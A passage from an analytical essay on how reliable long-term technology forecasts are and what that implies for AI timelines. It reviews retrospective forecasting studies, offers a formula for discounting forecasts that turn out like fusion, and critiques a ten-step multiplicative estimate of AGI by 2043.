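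Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and checked 435 of them by the same 30 percent rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its third column is Mullins's count of events that had happened divided by the number of forecasts.

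| Method | Forecasts | Within 30 percent | Happened at all | Average miss, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Extending trends by judgement | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |
| Random guess | | 21% | | |

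Mullins reports that every method beat a random guess, but the table shows that expert opinion did worse than guessing. The test checked only whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing. With so few forecasts, expert opinion was not significantly worse, and Mullins treated this as proof that it was better.

The experts did poorly, which contradicts the earlier finding that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen. But this may be only weak evidence against surveys of AI researchers, because all but one of the expert forecasts came from a single study, which RAND published in 1964. Some of its forecasts are also hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Half the numerical trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on population, which changes slowly. The results in the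 table may therefore depend more on the subjects people forecast than on their methods.

The two studies also differ on how a forecast's range affects its accuracy. In Mullins's data, forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as ten-year ones, with success rates of 37 and 34 percent. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Mullins's study, concluded that nobody should draw major conclusions from it.

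Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the accuracy of the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles.

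Kott and Perconti used an easier test than Fye's team. A technology passed if someone in any advanced country had built and qualified a working system, or offered one for sale, by 2020. Early arrival counted as success. The solar projection would pass this test, because the capacity existed well before 2030, but it would fail Fye's, which allowed only about six years either side. Kott and Perconti also removed phrases such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the forecasts, and they ran the army laboratory whose long-term research such forecasts help justify. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them.

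The split between information and physical technology also appears in Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), which reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely to arrive by 2000. Fewer than half arrived by then. About 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts were right, and Albright suggests that this was because costs in those fields were already falling steadily by 1967.

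The best statistical reason to doubt the comparison is that AI is an information technology, while fusion is a heavily physical one. This reason applies less well to full automation, which needs robots.

Fye's team and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But Mullins could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, so a fusion forecast would be left out of the average until a plant runs. Leaving out unfinished cases makes forecasters look more balanced than they are, so fusion may not be just an extreme case in a balanced distribution.

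### How far to mark a forecast down

Suppose someone gives even odds that AI will reach some level by a certain year. Suppose also that a share w of similar forecasts turn out like fusion, with no chance of coming true by the date. If the forecaster ignored that possibility, the chance becomes

0.5 × (1 − w)

With w at 0.2 the chance is 40 percent, which would change few people's plans, and with w at 0.8 it is 10 percent. Treating fusion as the only relevant case amounts to setting w at 1.

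The studies suggest some starting values, though none of them measured w directly.

| Basis for w | w | Chance by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti, information technology | 0.13 | 44% |
| Kott and Perconti, physical technology | 0.35 | 33% |
| Mullins, all events that had not happened | 0.44 | 28% |

The last value is probably too high for technology, because Mullins included forecasts of things like economic growth, which can't come true a few years late. Converting Fye's 14 percent success rate to a w of 0.86 would be a mistake, because the failures Fye counted include events that came early.

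The discount can also count the same doubt twice. The median expert on the LEAP panel already gave a 20 percent chance that AGI would not come this century, so if we multiply the panel's probabilities by 1 − w, w should include only the doubt that the experts overlooked.

The formula also has no place for forecasts that turn out like solar power. Let v be the share that come true well before the date. The chance is then

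0.5 × (1 − w − v) + v

If w and v are both 0.2, the probability returns to 50 percent. The comparison with fusion lowers the odds only to the extent that fusion-like cases outnumber solar-like ones.

Progress along the way should change w, but only if a fusion-like technology would probably have missed the milestone. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and AI reaches a milestone on time. If sound forecasts reach such milestones 80 percent of the time and fusion-like ones 30 percent, w falls to

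0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

If fusion-like forecasts would also reach it 80 percent of the time, w stays at 0.5. Fusion's triple product kept rising for decades without leading to a working power station, so another record on a familiar curve is weak evidence. For AI, better evidence would be success at tasks the curves don't measure, such as open-ended work that nobody can check automatically, or long tasks finished with 99 percent reliability.

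By these standards, w should be fairly low for a forecast that AI will pass some demanding test, where the record is good and passing the test is itself the goal. It should be higher for a forecast that machines will be able to do every job, because that depends on robots and reliability, and few of the measured trends track either.

### Multiplying ten steps

A forecaster can list everything that has to go right instead of looking for similar cases. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions. The essay counts AI as "transformative AGI" only if it does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at scale and for less than $25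 an hour.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
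| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The probabilities of steps that are not independent can still be multiplied, provided each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of A and B together is the chance of A times the chance of B *given A*, however closely the two are linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the obvious objection about independence, and each of their numbers is meant to be conditional in this way.

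The main difficulty is that such conditional chances are very hard to imagine. To estimate the fifth step, one has to picture a world that already has AGI that learns quickly, runs cheaply and operates good robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect computer hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold, so in most worlds where AGI is cheap, it must need fairly little compute. They write that chip manufacturing would then be easy, which makes their 46 percent for that step look low. Raising it to 80 percent gives 0.7 percent overall, so this correction alone doesn't make an early date likely.

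The cost step matters most. It rests on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it 80 percent likely that AGI would need a speed within a factor of ten thousand of that. Cotra's figure for the brain was about 10¹⁵, which is below their range.

Current prices also suggest that 16 percent was too low an estimate of the chance of reaching $25 an hour. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost roughly $50 for each hour they run. Those agents are not AGI, and their frequent failures raise the cost of finished work, but they work several times faster than people. If the chance of reaching $25 an hour were 80 percent, the overall probability would be 2 percent.

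Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low result, whatever the steps are. With ten steps, the average chance per step must be about 93 percent to reach even odds. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 95 percent on any step can't get past 60 percent with ten steps, or 36 percent with twenty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they think theirs is fair because every step is necessary. That is reasonable under their definition, but AGI in the sense of matching people at most intellectual tasks doesn't require the robots or much of the growth in chips and power.

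Lists of required steps are still useful, and one might have helped fusion forecasters who looked only at breakeven, but a list can also omit the step that fails. Magnetic fusion in the United States lost funding when oil became cheap and control of Congress changed. The closest of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps concerns a severe depression, which they give a 5 percent chance of derailing AGI.

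The same method would have given a badly wrong forecast in 1933. A physicist who agreed with Rutherford might have listed five steps to a reactor: finding a nucleus that neutrons can split, showing that it releases more neutrons, purifying enough material, persuading someone to pay, and keeping the reaction under control. At 30 percent each, the chance of all five is about 0.2 percent. All five happened within nine years, because each discovery made people hurry towards the next and war led the US government to pay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count war only as a cause of delay, so their method leaves out this way that war can speed up a technology.
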